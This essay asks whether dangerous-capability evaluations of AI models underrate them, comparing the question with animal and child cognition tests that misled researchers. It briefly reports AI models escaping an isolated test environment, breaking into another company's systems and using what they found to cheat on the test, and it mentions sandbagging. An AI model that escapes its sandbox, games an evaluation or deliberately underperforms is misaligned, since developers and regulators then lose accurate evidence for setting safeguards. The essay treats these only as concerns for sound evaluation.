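# Do dangerous-capability evaluations underestimate AI? Lessons from tests that underrated animals and children

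## What is anthropodenial, and why does it matter for testing AI?

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) say they believe researchers make a mistake when they conclude that a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, lacks an ability because it failed a test. They introduce this mistake with the example of a student who knows the material but fails an exam because she is too nervous to think. Her mark accurately reflects what she wrote but is misleading about what she knows.

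Researchers who study animals and young children drew that inference many times in the last century, and some of them later found out how their tests had misled them. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word anthropodenial for an attitude that makes the inference tempting when the subjects are animals. The same inference now matters for AI. Developers and governments run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. A low score can be a reason to release the model with fewer safeguards. If the model scored low for the same kind of reason as the student, those safeguards will be too weak.

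### De Waal's word and his critics

De Waal, who spent much of his career studying chimpanzees, introduced the term in a 1997 magazine article, *Are we in anthropodenial?* People had recognized anthropomorphism, the habit of giving human qualities to things that are not human, as a fault since the Greek philosopher Xenophanes mocked Homer for writing about gods as if they were people. The opposite fault had no name. De Waal defined anthropodenial as "a blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals", or to the animal-like characteristics of humans. *As Smart Emotional Apes We're Not Alone So Let's Get Over It* reproduces his later definition, an "a priori rejection of humanlike traits in other animals". This definition is harsher and narrower, since it excludes people who overlook a trait without having ruled it out beforehand.

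De Waal was arguing against behaviorists, who follow the psychologist B. F. Skinner and explain animal behavior as responses shaped by reward and punishment. One of de Waal's chimpanzees would fill her mouth at a tap, mingle with her companions for minutes with her lips closed, and then spray visitors. A behaviorist would say that the visitors' shrieks had rewarded her for spraying, and would not credit her with a plan. De Waal thought nobody would describe a human prankster this way, and he saw the double standard as a remnant of René Descartes's doctrine that animals are automatons.

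De Waal argued from parsimony, the rule that an explanation should assume as little as possible. His opponents had long used the same rule as a reason not to credit animals with thoughts. In 1996 a gorilla at a zoo near Chicago picked up a three-year-old boy who had fallen into her enclosure and carried him to a door. Some scientists suggested that her maternal instinct was confused, since people had raised her and taught her parenting with a stuffed toy. De Waal answered that nobody would hold a similar upbringing against a man who rescued a dog. He argued that when two closely related species act alike, the explanation that assumes the least is that similar mental processes lie behind the acts. *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits* makes the same point with a joke from a writer named Cartmill, that no physiologist has ever forbidden colleagues from attributing an animal's urine to humanlike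 kidneys.

In *What are Animals?* (2007), the psychologist Clive Wynne argued that readmitting anthropomorphism, even in a careful form, "risks bringing back the dirty bathwater as we rescue the baby". His main complaint was that words such as "remorse" come from everyday talk about minds and explain nothing. Dog owners say a dog feels remorse when it cowers beside a broken vase. Wynne had noticed that puppies cower only after someone has scolded them over damage, and that a sensitive dog may cower over damage it did not do. He proposed that the broken object had become a signal for a scolding, as the bell became a signal for food in Pavlov's experiments. Experimenters can test the predictions of that proposal. Wynne made a similar complaint about a 2003 experiment by Sarah Brosnan and de Waal, in which monkeys refused a poor reward after seeing another monkey get a better one. The monkeys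 also refused it when a better reward was in view but no other monkey received it, so the refusals could be explained without a sense of unfairness.

Gordon Burghardt, whom Wynne had also criticized, replied that Wynne had confused where a hypothesis comes from with whether it survives a test. A researcher may get an idea by asking what she would do in the animal's place, and then test it with an experiment. Burghardt (2007), in *Critical Anthropomorphism, Uncritical Anthropocentrism, and Naïve Nominalism*, also pointed out that Wynne had offered his account of the guilty dog without any data. De Waal had described a similar method, in which a researcher who suspects that chimpanzees deceive each other works out what would demonstrate it.

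The writer Rik Smits raised a different objection in *Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence*, a review of one of de Waal's later books. He accused de Waal of replacing one dogma, that animals are mere response machines, with another, that no fundamental mental difference separates them from humans. He objected that de Waal treated the second idea as a settled fact and went looking for illustrations, though Smits did not object to it as a hypothesis.

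These criticisms seriously weaken de Waal's claim that apes share much of our inner life. They weaken the warning against deciding beforehand what an animal lacks much less, because refusing to look is unscientific by Wynne's standards as well as de Waal's. The two camps also disagree less about method than their tone suggests. Wynne endorsed a proposal by the psychologist William Timberlake to study a lion through the lion's own senses and responses, and Burghardt challenged Wynne to find any essential difference between that proposal and Burghardt's own approach.

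### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker actually says, slips included. Psychologists now apply this distinction to abilities of every kind. Millière and Rathkopf restate it without the word "knowledge", because some people would object that a machine knows nothing. In their version, performance is how closely a system's behavior meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

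Performance can differ from competence in either direction. A student who cheats performs well without competence, which can lead to over-attribution, or crediting a subject with an ability it lacks. A nervous student may perform badly despite being competent, which can lead to under-attribution, or concluding that a subject lacks an ability it has. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) urge AI researchers to guard against both errors, as animal behavior researchers have had to do since a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do sums but was picking up cues from his owner.

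According to Millière and Rathkopf, AI researchers scrutinize a model's successes more than its failures. When a model succeeds, they ask whether it memorized the answers or found a shortcut. When it fails, they seldom ask whether something other than a lack of ability caused the failure. Millière and Rathkopf suspect this habit comes from a reasonable wish to resist hype, but they think entrenching one bias is a poor way to fight another.

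A common cause of misleading failure is an auxiliary task demand, which is something a test requires that isn't part of the ability it is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is independent of that ability. Suppose a test asks a model to find the flaw in a program and submit the answer in a file with an exact layout, and the model finds the flaw but gets the layout wrong. If the tester wanted to know whether the model can find flaws, it failed on an auxiliary demand. But if the tester wanted to know whether it can carry out a whole attack without human help, handling files correctly is part of the ability and the failure counts. Testers therefore have to define exactly what a test is for before they can tell which demands are auxiliary. They also can't rely on their own sense of what is easy, since a step that is trivial for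 a person may be hard for a model.

If researchers blame the test conditions every time a subject fails, no result can count against their claim that it has the ability. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that many cognitive scientists doubt competence and performance can be separated as cleanly as Chomsky's followers hold. The distinction is most useful when researchers identify a specific obstacle, remove it and test again.

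### What the tests of AI models are for

Leading AI companies formed the Frontier Model Forum as their industry association. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how they test their most advanced models. The tests typically cover sophisticated cyberattacks, autonomous AI research, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member company's published safety framework names advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

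In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, proposes that a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. By this criterion, an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous. If a model explained uranium enrichment to would-be bomb makers, most would still be stuck without centrifuges. Cyberattacks have few such physical constraints. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

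Developers compare the results of these tests with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon of mass destruction. Some companies list in advance the safeguards a model at the threshold must have. Others add safeguards and then reassess the remaining risk.

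The comparison itself can take several forms, which the Frontier Model Forum describes in order of rising effort:

- In a relative assessment, the developer checks whether the new model scores below an older one that was safe enough to release. If it does, the developer may treat the new model as safe enough too.
- In a bottleneck assessment, experts name a skill that stands between an attacker and serious harm, such as laboratory technique. If the model cannot supply that skill, the developer may conclude that the obstacle would remain even if everyone had the model.
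- In a threat simulation, people work through a harmless imitation of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the developer measures how much the model helped.

Each of these can clear a model on the grounds that it did not do the task, or did not help enough, and so the risk is low enough. The procedure therefore relies on the same inference that misjudged the nervous student. That does not make it unsound, because failure on a good test is evidence of inability, but the safety conclusion is only as reliable as the test. The Forum advises developers to check whether a low score has some other cause, such as the model refusing to answer or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

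### Getting a model to show what it can do

Elicitation means getting an AI model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, agent software, extra computing or further training, much as an examiner might calm a nervous student. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, lists some common techniques. Testers can prompt the model to break a task into parts, connect it to a command line or the internet, collect many answers and keep the best one, or have several copies of the model criticize each other's work. The Institute cites research in which such techniques improved results about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing used for training. Two teams testing the same model could therefore report abilities as different as those of successive generations of models.

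Much of the difference can come from the scaffold, which is software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A scaffold can pass the model's commands to a computer, return the output, and repeat this until the task is finished or the model reaches a limit. That limit is often a token budget, the amount of text, counted in word pieces called tokens, that a model may process in one attempt. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a small budget cuts them off partway through. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to asking a student to do in her head a problem she could solve at once with pen and paper. A larger budget can let the same model solve a problem it had failed, with no change in its training.

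Under-elicitation means testing a model with too little or unsuitable elicitation, and European policy already addresses it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice is meant to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must use elicitation that is at least as good as the state of the art and matches what potential misusers of the model could manage, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

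In the philosophical definition, "ideal conditions" could mean almost anything, including tools and budgets that nobody has. For a safety test, the clause about misusers limits them to conditions that a capable and determined attacker could actually arrange. A lone amateur and a state intelligence service can arrange very different conditions, so a model that stays below a threshold when the amateur uses it may cross it when the intelligence service does.

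### How far the comparison with animals goes

In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) apply de Waal's term "anthropodenial" to people who dismiss a model's capacity because the model does not achieve it in a recognizably human way, or who hold models to standards that humans would not meet either. Such people surely exist, but the term fits most dangerous-capability testing badly, and there are two reasons to use it with care.

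Anthropodenial is a prejudice, but an evaluator can miss an ability without being prejudiced. A team that fully expects a model to be dangerous and looks hard for the danger will still get a low score if its scaffold crashes or its token budget is too small. Telling that team to keep an open mind would not help, because it needs better software and more time. In de Waal's 1997 examples, people saw the chimpanzee spray the visitors and the gorilla carry the boy to the door, then explained the behavior away. In a poorly elicited test, the behavior never appears, so there is nothing to explain away.

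De Waal's argument from parsimony does not apply to language models either. It rests on the short evolutionary distance between apes and humans, and language models have no evolutionary relationship to humans. His work gives no reason to presume that a model has some untested ability, humanlike or otherwise.

The cases share the step from "it failed" to "it cannot". A behaviorist may take that step because he expected the ape to fail, and an AI developer may take it because the release date is close and the test was the best one available. Both are assuming that the subject would have succeeded if it had the ability, which the failure alone can't confirm. Researchers can check that assumption by changing the test, and animal researchers have been doing so for much longer than AI researchers.

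## How have tests hidden what animals can do?

If an animal fails because a test is flawed, it should succeed on a better one. Researchers have shown this with several species, and the flaws they found fall into five rough groups. Sometimes the equipment did not suit the animal's body or senses. Some tasks required a second skill besides the one being measured. Others put the animal in a social situation where it had little reason to show what it knew. A problem could also take a form that made sense to one species but not to another. And in comparisons of apes with children, the two groups had often led such different lives that nobody could tell which differences came from the species. A couple of the famous examples are weaker evidence than their retellings suggest.

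### Equipment that does not suit the animal

Gibbons, small Asian apes that travel by swinging from branches, were once judged less intelligent than other primates because of how they responded to a test with strings. De Waal described the test in *Different Minds*, an interview for *Scientific American* (Mirsky, 2016). Experimenters set out several strings, only one of which led to food, and the gibbons did nothing. The researcher Benjamin Beck then realized that a gibbon's long hands are good for hanging from a tree but bad for picking up a string. When he rearranged the strings so that gibbons could grab them, they did as well as other primates.

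In a 1967 experiment, Beck gave four gibbons a set of problems with the ends of the strings raised off the table. In the simplest, a gibbon had only to pull in a string with banana on the end, which took about nine seconds on average. In the hardest, Beck ran the string around a peg, so that the gibbon had to pull an end that at first moved the banana further away. All four solved it, in an average of 94 seconds, and Beck thought they had matched or beaten the chimpanzees in Wolfgang Köhler's classic studies of problem solving. But they nearly always pulled the wrong end first, often repeatedly, and every gibbon also pulled in a string that had no food attached. Gibbons can clearly use strings to get food, but it is harder to say how well they understand what they are doing.

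It is also unclear what went wrong in the earlier test. Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart*, a review of de Waal's book, says that gibbons in that test had to reach for a banana with a thin stick, which is a different task from Beck's. Beck also raised the strings from the start, so his experiment could not show that the same gibbons would have failed with flat ones. His positive result has held up better than the explanation for the earlier failure. In *A cooperation experiment with white-handed gibbons (Hylobates lar)*, three gibbons at a Swedish wildlife park learned to pull a rope for food and soon needed only a few seconds to do it.

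Blaming an animal's body for poor test results can be a mistake, too. *Patterned-String Tasks* reports that cockatiels, a kind of parrot, could haul up food on a hanging string, some with the beak alone, even though they make little use of their feet when they eat. They fell further behind galahs, another parrot species, on problems that tested visual and spatial skills. These results did not support the reasonable guess that clumsiness held cockatiels back.

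Tests of elephants must account for their senses as well as their bodies. De Waal told Mirsky that elephants refuse to pick up a stick to reach food because holding it in the trunk interferes with smelling the food. But they will move a box under food that hangs too high. An experimenter who offered only sticks would conclude that elephants cannot use tools.

Mirror tests raise a similar difficulty. In the mark test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup developed for chimpanzees, a researcher puts paint on a part of the animal's body that it can see only in a mirror. If the animal looks in the mirror and then touches the paint, it has presumably recognized its reflection. An early study gave two Asian elephants a fairly small mirror, well out of reach of their trunks. The elephants failed the test, although *Sociality and self-awareness in animals* notes that they could use a mirror to find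 food.

Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006), in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, suspected that a mirror's size matters and that an animal needs to explore its surface before learning what it does. They put up an elephant-proof mirror almost two and a half meters square in a yard at the Bronx Zoo. Two of the three elephants tried to climb the wall to look behind it. All three then began doing things they did not do without the mirror, such as eating right in front of it, and one used her trunk to pull her ear slowly toward the glass.

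For the mark test, a keeper painted a white cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible cross on the other, in case an elephant could feel or smell the paint. An elephant named Happy touched her head on or near the white cross 12 times while she was at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it, and she never touched near the invisible one. The other two elephants touched neither cross.

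Happy passed only on that first day. She failed on two later marking days, and when the team marked all three elephants again after two months, none touched the paint. Plotnik and colleagues suggest that elephants soon lose interest in a harmless mark, and that an animal that throws mud and dust over itself may not care about a smear of paint. They add that in some studies fewer than half of the chimpanzees pass. These explanations are plausible, but similar ones could excuse almost any failed test, and the study did not test them. *Sociality and self-awareness in animals* calls the case for elephants "very uncertain" because it rests on one animal. According to *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, only the evidence on chimpanzees, and to a lesser degree on orangutans, is generally accepted. The bigger mirror did lead all three elephants to behave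 in ways that look like self-inspection, which is probably a better reason to doubt the old result than Happy's single pass.

Belugas fit the same pattern as elephants. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026) tested four belugas in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*. Two inspected themselves at the mirror, and one of those two passed a single mark test.

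We learn less from a failed mark test than from a passed one. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* cites a study in which only two of 82 children from rural Kenya passed, and suggests that culture or early experience with mirrors may explain the result. Nobody supposes that the other 80 had no sense of self. A test without a mirror avoids this problem. In *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, Dale and Plotnik (2017) had elephants stand on a mat, pick up a stick tied to it, and hand the stick to a person, which they could do only if they first stepped off the mat. The elephants stepped off significantly more often than in control trials, where they had no need to. This shows that an elephant can treat its own body as an obstacle, a narrower ability than self-recognition, but the test doesn't depend on an interest in mirrors or paint.

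### A second task inside the first

A test can suit an animal's body and still require too much at once. The trap tube is a clear horizontal tube with food inside and a trap under a hole in its floor. The animal gets a stick and has to push the food out of the end away from the hole. Researchers treated the task as a benchmark of whether primates understand cause and effect, and primates did badly. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Flexible Tool Use in Great Apes* (Völter and Call, 2014) reports that in early studies, one of four capuchin monkeys learned to solve it, as did two of five chimpanzees in one study and three of seven in another, after 50 to 200 attempts.

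Seed, Call and colleagues (2009), in *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, suspected that having to use a stick made the trap problem harder for chimpanzees. They built a version that required no tool, and all eight of their chimpanzees learned to avoid the trap, in 40 to 100 trials. The team then gave a new trap task to 15 chimpanzees, seven of which had practiced on the earlier box. About half of each group had to use a tool. Chimpanzees did better if they had practiced, and also if they didn't have to use a tool.

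This is much stronger evidence than the gibbon story, because the researchers varied the suspected obstacle within one experiment. But Völter and Call point out that only one of the eight unpracticed chimpanzees solved the new task. With so few successes, we can learn little about how the tool affects beginners by comparing those who had it with those who didn't.

Völter and Call used a maze with three levels, in which an ape had to move a piece of food sideways along each level and drop it through gaps while avoiding traps. They first compared 21 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans that were new to the maze. Some used their fingers and some used a stick, and those using their fingers did better. The apes with sticks failed to learn to avoid the traps. They did about as well as apes that could see only colored signs of where the traps were, and not how the traps blocked the way. But apes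 that had already mastered the maze had no trouble when they had to use a stick. Völter and Call think a beginner with a stick has to watch two relations at once, between the stick and the food and between the food and the surface under it, and that this uses up the attention needed to learn about the traps. So the auxiliary demand of using a stick stopped beginners from acquiring the skill during the test, which is a different effect from lowering the score of apes that already have it.

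The old scores correctly showed that most chimpanzees can't get food past a trap with a stick without a lot of practice, but they were a poor guide to whether chimpanzees can learn that food falls into holes.

In another version of the trap-tube test, experimenters turned the tube over so that the trap pointed upward and could do no harm. If an animal kept avoiding the trap, they took this as a sign that it had learned a blind rule and did not understand the trap. Another team then checked this control on human adults, whose ability is not in doubt. The adults also tended to avoid the harmless trap, since they lost nothing by doing so. Failing this control is therefore not a reliable sign that a chimpanzee lacks understanding.

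Small changes in materials can affect results as much as the presence of a tool. *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (Seed, Hanus and Call, 2011) describes great apes that had to choose between two objects leading to food, one intact and one broken. The apes chose correctly without training when the objects were string or cloth, but the same apes did no better than chance over six trials when the objects were two wooden canes placed around the food. A researcher who had used only the canes would have reported that apes do not understand that a pulled object has to be in one piece.

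A researcher who used only the string test might have overstated what the apes could do, because an ape could pass by learning to avoid whichever side has a visible gap. Seed and colleagues checked this by covering the middle of the real strings with a lid and sticking a broken and an unbroken string on top, directly above the real ones. The gap was still visible and still showed which side to avoid. Eight of 12 chimpanzees and bonobos solved the problem with the real strings in view, but none solved the covered version in 100 trials. If the apes had only been learning to avoid gaps, the lid should not have made so much difference. The easier test therefore revealed an ability, and the harder version helped to show that it was more than avoiding gaps.

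### Begging from people and competing with rivals

In 1996 Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy published a long series of experiments on whether young chimpanzees understand seeing. A chimpanzee could beg for food from either of two people, only one of whom could see the chimpanzee. The chimpanzees preferred a person who faced them to one whose back was turned. But they were about as likely to beg from someone with a bucket over her head as from someone who held a bucket beside her head. They seemed not to realize that a person has to see a gesture to respond to it.

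Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) recount how other researchers came to doubt this conclusion. Almost all the negative laboratory results came from experiments in which chimpanzees had to communicate cooperatively with humans, for example by requesting food or interpreting a pointing finger. But many of the observations in the wild that hinted at an understanding of other minds involved competition between chimpanzees. Perhaps chimpanzees pay attention to what others see when competing for food, but not when asking for help.

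In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), Hare, Call and colleagues put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee in rooms on opposite sides of a third room that held two pieces of food ("conspecifics" are members of the same species). The dominant chimpanzee took almost all the food that it could both see and reach. But when a barrier hid one piece from the dominant, the subordinate often got it.

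The subordinate might have been reacting to the dominant's movements, going for whatever food its rival left alone. To rule this out, the researchers gave the subordinate a small head start, so it had to choose before the dominant entered. It still preferred the hidden piece. In a follow-up study, *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (2001), Hare, Call and Tomasello tested whether subordinates also keep track of what a rival has seen earlier. Subordinates were more likely to approach food if the dominant had not watched someone hide it, according to a summary in Hare et al. (2006).

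A skeptic can still say that the subordinates followed a rule such as "avoid food that a dominant is facing", without understanding what seeing is. *Do capuchin monkeys know what conspecifics do and do not see* (Hare et al., 2002) describes the earlier literature as stuck on this kind of dispute, with critics attributing positive results to simple learning and negative results to artificial experiments. The head start weakens the simple-learning objection but doesn't rule out every version of it.

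The later experiments do not contradict Povinelli and Eddy's finding that chimpanzees begged from people with buckets on their heads, but they do limit what anyone can conclude from it. It is still unclear why the results differed, because the set-ups differed in several ways. Povinelli and Eddy had chimpanzees beg from humans and used odd objects such as buckets. The later experiments had chimpanzees compete with other chimpanzees to take food, and used ordinary barriers. Competition may be the difference that mattered, but comparing these experiments cannot establish that.

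Competition does not make chimpanzees succeed at everything. Bräuer, Call and Tomasello (2007) tested whether chimpanzees competing for food also consider what a rival can hear, and concluded that they do not. This makes the positive results on what a rival can see more believable, because if chimpanzees succeeded at every competitive test, one would suspect that competition had made the tests too easy.

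### A problem that suits a fish

An unsuitable test can also disadvantage species that are more like us. Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish. Some of these larger fish live nearby and will wait their turn, while others are passing through and go elsewhere if they have to wait. A cleaner that serves the visitors first gets to feed on both.

In 2012 Lucie Salwiczek and colleagues turned this into a test that they could also give to primates. The animal saw two plates that looked different but held the same food. The experimenter took one of the plates away unless the animal ate from it first, so the animal could eat from both only by starting with that plate. Adult cleaner fish quickly learned which plate to choose first. Most of the capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and orangutans were still choosing at chance level after 100 trials.

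Laurent Prétôt and colleagues followed this up in 2016 by moving the task to a computer, which removed the human experimenter as a possible distraction and made every trial the same. In a second study, they changed the task again to make it closer to how primates live. With these changes, monkeys did about as well overall as the fish had in the original. Monkeys can therefore learn that one choice leaves a second reward available and the other doesn't. Why they failed with the plates is still open to interpretation, because the new versions differed from the old one in more than one way.

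The test favored the fish because it was modeled on what the fish does every day. Anthropodenial does not explain why the monkeys and apes did worse, since people had expected them to beat the fish.

### Apes from institutions and children from homes

Studies that compare apes with human children may give both groups the same test under very different conditions. Scotto (2024), in *The Anthropocentric Bias in Animal Cognition*, collects several complaints about this. In studies of whether chimpanzees and children understand what others think, the children deal with members of their own species, while the apes deal with humans they may not know. De Waal commented that "all we are testing is the ape's theory of the human mind". The primatologist Christophe Boesch argued in 2007 that an ape's results depend heavily on how well it knows and trusts the researcher.

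The psychologists David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins have raised a broader objection about the subjects' lives before the test. Most of the apes in these studies grew up in institutions such as laboratories and zoos, while the children grew up at home with their families. If the children are better at following a pointing finger, the reason may be that they are human, or that people have pointed things out to them every day since they were born. The comparison cannot separate these two explanations, however many apes and children take part, because every child differs from every ape in both respects.

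Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, who have run many such experiments, defended comparisons of apes and humans in a 2008 reply to Boesch. Their own research gives these comparisons some support. Captive chimpanzees outwitted rivals in competition for hidden food, and zoo chimpanzees learned to steer food around traps, so captivity had not impaired all their abilities. If apes from the same kind of institution do well on one test and badly on another, a generally poor upbringing cannot by itself explain the bad result.

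That answers the claim that institutions make apes stupid, but Leavens and colleagues need only a weaker claim. The apes may lack practice in cooperating with people, which would matter for pointing and begging but not for racing a rival to a piece of fruit. The critics seem right to me on this point. Many ape–child comparisons show only that particular apes did worse than particular children, for reasons the studies could not identify. Researchers could learn more by comparing apes with different upbringings, although a complete design would also require raising children in a zoo, which they cannot do.

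### Macphail's challenge

Each of these cases began with someone who suspected a particular fault in a test. In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail made the suspicion general. He reviewed experiments on learning and problem solving in fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and concluded that nobody had demonstrated a difference in intelligence between any two groups of non-human vertebrates. When one species did better than another, the cause could be what he called "contextual variables", such as how well the animals perceived the materials, how easily they could make the required movement, and how much they wanted the reward. Until someone had ruled these out, he thought, the reasonable assumption was that the species did not differ in intelligence, even if they were apes and goldfish.

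In an interview with Mirsky, de Waal described a laboratory test in which monkeys and chimpanzees had to put an arm through a sleeve and tell objects apart by touch. The monkeys would work through 100 or 200 trials well. Two young chimpanzees got the first 10 or 20 right and then wanted to play with de Waal and tickle him, so their overall scores were lower. Anyone who saw only the averages would have ranked the chimpanzees below the monkeys in ability, but the early trials showed that the chimpanzees could do the task before they lost interest in it.

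The psychologist M. E. Bitterman had already proposed a way to deal with this problem. Seed and colleagues, citing him, list reasons unrelated to intelligence why an animal may fail a task: it may be less dexterous, less motivated or more easily distracted, find the task harder to perceive, or have its attention caught by something irrelevant. Researchers can't remove these differences by treating every species alike. A day without food affects a rat and a fish differently, and no one knows how to make the two equally hungry. But researchers can test the fish when it is slightly hungry, quite hungry and very hungry. If it fails every time, and the rat succeeds across a similar range, then hunger probably does not explain the difference. Bitterman called this control by systematic variation, and researchers can do the same with the size of the reward, the brightness of the lights and other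 conditions.

Bitterman applied this method to a task in which an animal learns that one of two options brings food, and then the experimenter repeatedly switches which one does. Rats adjust faster as the switches continue. In Bitterman's early experiments fish did not, and he took this as evidence of a real difference in how fish and rats learn. Later experiments with other training conditions did find improvement in goldfish. The method was sound, but he drew his conclusion before anyone had varied the training conditions that mattered.

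The main objection to Bitterman's remedy is that there is no complete list of conditions, so a defender of the fish can always name one that nobody has tried. Conditions can also interact. For example, a brighter light may help only if the reward is large. Five conditions with four settings each make 1,024 combinations, far more than any laboratory will run on animals that need days or weeks to learn a task. If researchers had to try everything before concluding that an animal lacks an ability, they could never draw that conclusion.

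But the objection also applies to Macphail, because no failure could count against his assumption of equal intelligence. The studies in this literature that overturned negative results began with a more specific suspicion. Seed and colleagues suspected that the stick was the obstacle in the trap-tube test, which implied that chimpanzees should do better without it. They could have been wrong, as the guess about the cockatiels' feet was. Each time researchers remove a plausible obstacle and the animal still fails, the case for a real inability gets somewhat stronger, though it never becomes a proof.

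How far to take the search then depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do and partly on how many times the subject can usefully be tested. Elephants have long memories, and by the end of the Bronx Zoo study, Plotnik and colleagues had used so much paint on their three elephants that the researchers did not expect any of the animals to pass the mark test again, even if they understood mirrors.

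## How have tests hidden what children can do?

Unlike elephants, young children can tell an experimenter what they think. But even a child who knows the answer to a question has to understand the words, work out what the adult wants, and hold back the first reply that comes to mind. Babies cannot answer questions, so psychologists long judged them by what they reached for, but reaching also takes skill.

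Researchers have spent decades removing such demands from tests of three abilities: knowing that moving objects around doesn't change how many there are, knowing that hidden things still exist, and knowing that another person can be mistaken. Easier tests nearly always made children look capable at a younger age. Psychologists still argue about whether the children who passed them really had the ability.

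### Conservation of number

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget used the word conservation for the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. In his test for number, the experimenter lays out two matching rows, for example ten red checkers opposite ten blue ones, and the child agrees that the rows have the same number. While the child watches, the experimenter spreads out one row, then asks again whether the rows have the same number. According to Gelman (1978), in *Cognitive Development*, children of five or younger typically say that the longer row has more, while children of seven or eight answer much as adults do. Piaget concluded that the younger children lack the logical rules needed to reason about how properties such as length and number relate.

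Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, point out that many researchers have obtained these answers from children but disagree about what the failures mean. A child who understands conservation could still fail because she misunderstands "more", because the longer row distracts her, or because she wonders why the adult moved the checkers and asked the same question twice.

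James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson suspected that the adult's behavior misled children. When an adult says "watch me", rearranges a row and then asks about the rows, a child may reasonably think the question is about whatever the adult just changed. So in 1974 they made the rearranging look like the work of a teddy bear. JoVE, a journal that publishes experiments on video, describes the procedure. The experimenter introduces a "naughty" bear that sometimes escapes from its box and spoils the game. After the child has judged the rows equal, the experimenter acts surprised, uses the bear's paws to push one row together, and has the child put the bear away. The experimenter then asks the usual question in the usual words.

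McGarrigle and Donaldson tested 80 children between four and six, using counters and lengths of string. When the experimenter deliberately rearranged the objects, only 13 children (16%) recognized that the number or length had stayed the same. When a teddy bear seemed to rearrange them by accident, 50 (63%) did. JoVE's demonstration with 20 children gave similar results, with 12% and 62% correct. More than a third of the answers in the bear version were still wrong, so the adult's behavior cannot explain every failure.

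It may not explain every success either. A child busy watching a naughty bear might say "the same" because she paid no attention to what it did to the counters. Chris Moore and Douglas Frye tested this in 1986 by having the bear sometimes add or remove a counter, which made "the same" the wrong answer, and many children still said it. Some of the 50 successes may therefore have come from distraction, but a test in which "the same" is always correct cannot show how many.

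Susan Rose and Marion Blank, also in 1974, studied the effect of repeating the question. In *Is there an equal (amount of) juice?*, Baucal, Arcidiacono and Budjevac (2012) illustrate the problem with a parent who asks "Did you wash your hands?", hears "yes", and asks again. The child learns that a repeated question means the first answer was wrong. Rose and Blank asked the question only after the change. Six-year-olds were then more likely to answer correctly, according to a summary by the educational film-maker ShortCutsTV (2011).

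Judith Samuel and Peter Bryant repeated this in 1984 with 252 children aged five to eight. Five-year-olds gave about 29% correct answers when asked twice and 39% when asked once, while eight-year-olds gave 86% and 89%. Asking once helped, but age made a much larger difference. Children who saw only the final arrangement did worse than those who watched the change and answered one question, so the one-question group must have learned something from watching that they could not get from the final arrangement.

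Later tests of the repeated question have given mixed results. Baucal and colleagues tested 104 Serbian schoolchildren, about seven and a half years old on average, with glasses of liquid. In the standard task, the experimenter poured the liquid from one glass into a taller, thinner one. In a modified task, he poured it into an identical glass, so the children had no visible reason to change their answers. Still, 58 of the 104 changed them. Poor logic doesn't easily explain this result, which suggests that something about the conversation misled them.

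But if the conversation were the whole problem, children who kept their answer in the modified task should have passed the standard one, and 28 of those 46 children failed it. A child misled by repetition should also fail both tasks, yet 11 of the 58 who changed their answer in the modified task passed the standard one. Baucal and Stepanović (2006), in *Conservation or conversation*, had already found results that did not fit the hypothesis when they gave the same pair of tasks to 58 children. Children's answers also depended partly on which task came first. In the larger study, 34 of 50 children changed their answer when the modified task came first, compared with 24 of 54 when it came second.

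Changing a single noun can change how well children do on a test. Ellen Markman gave four- and five-year-olds the ordinary number task, but described the rows to some of them with words for groups, such as "army" and "forest", and to others with "soldiers" and "trees". Gelman and Baillargeon report that the children who heard words for groups got 3.2 out of 4 judgments right on average and could justify them, while the others did poorly. Both groups saw the same rows, so the longer row was equally distracting. Markman argues that a number belongs to a whole collection, and that "army" leads a child to think of the collection.

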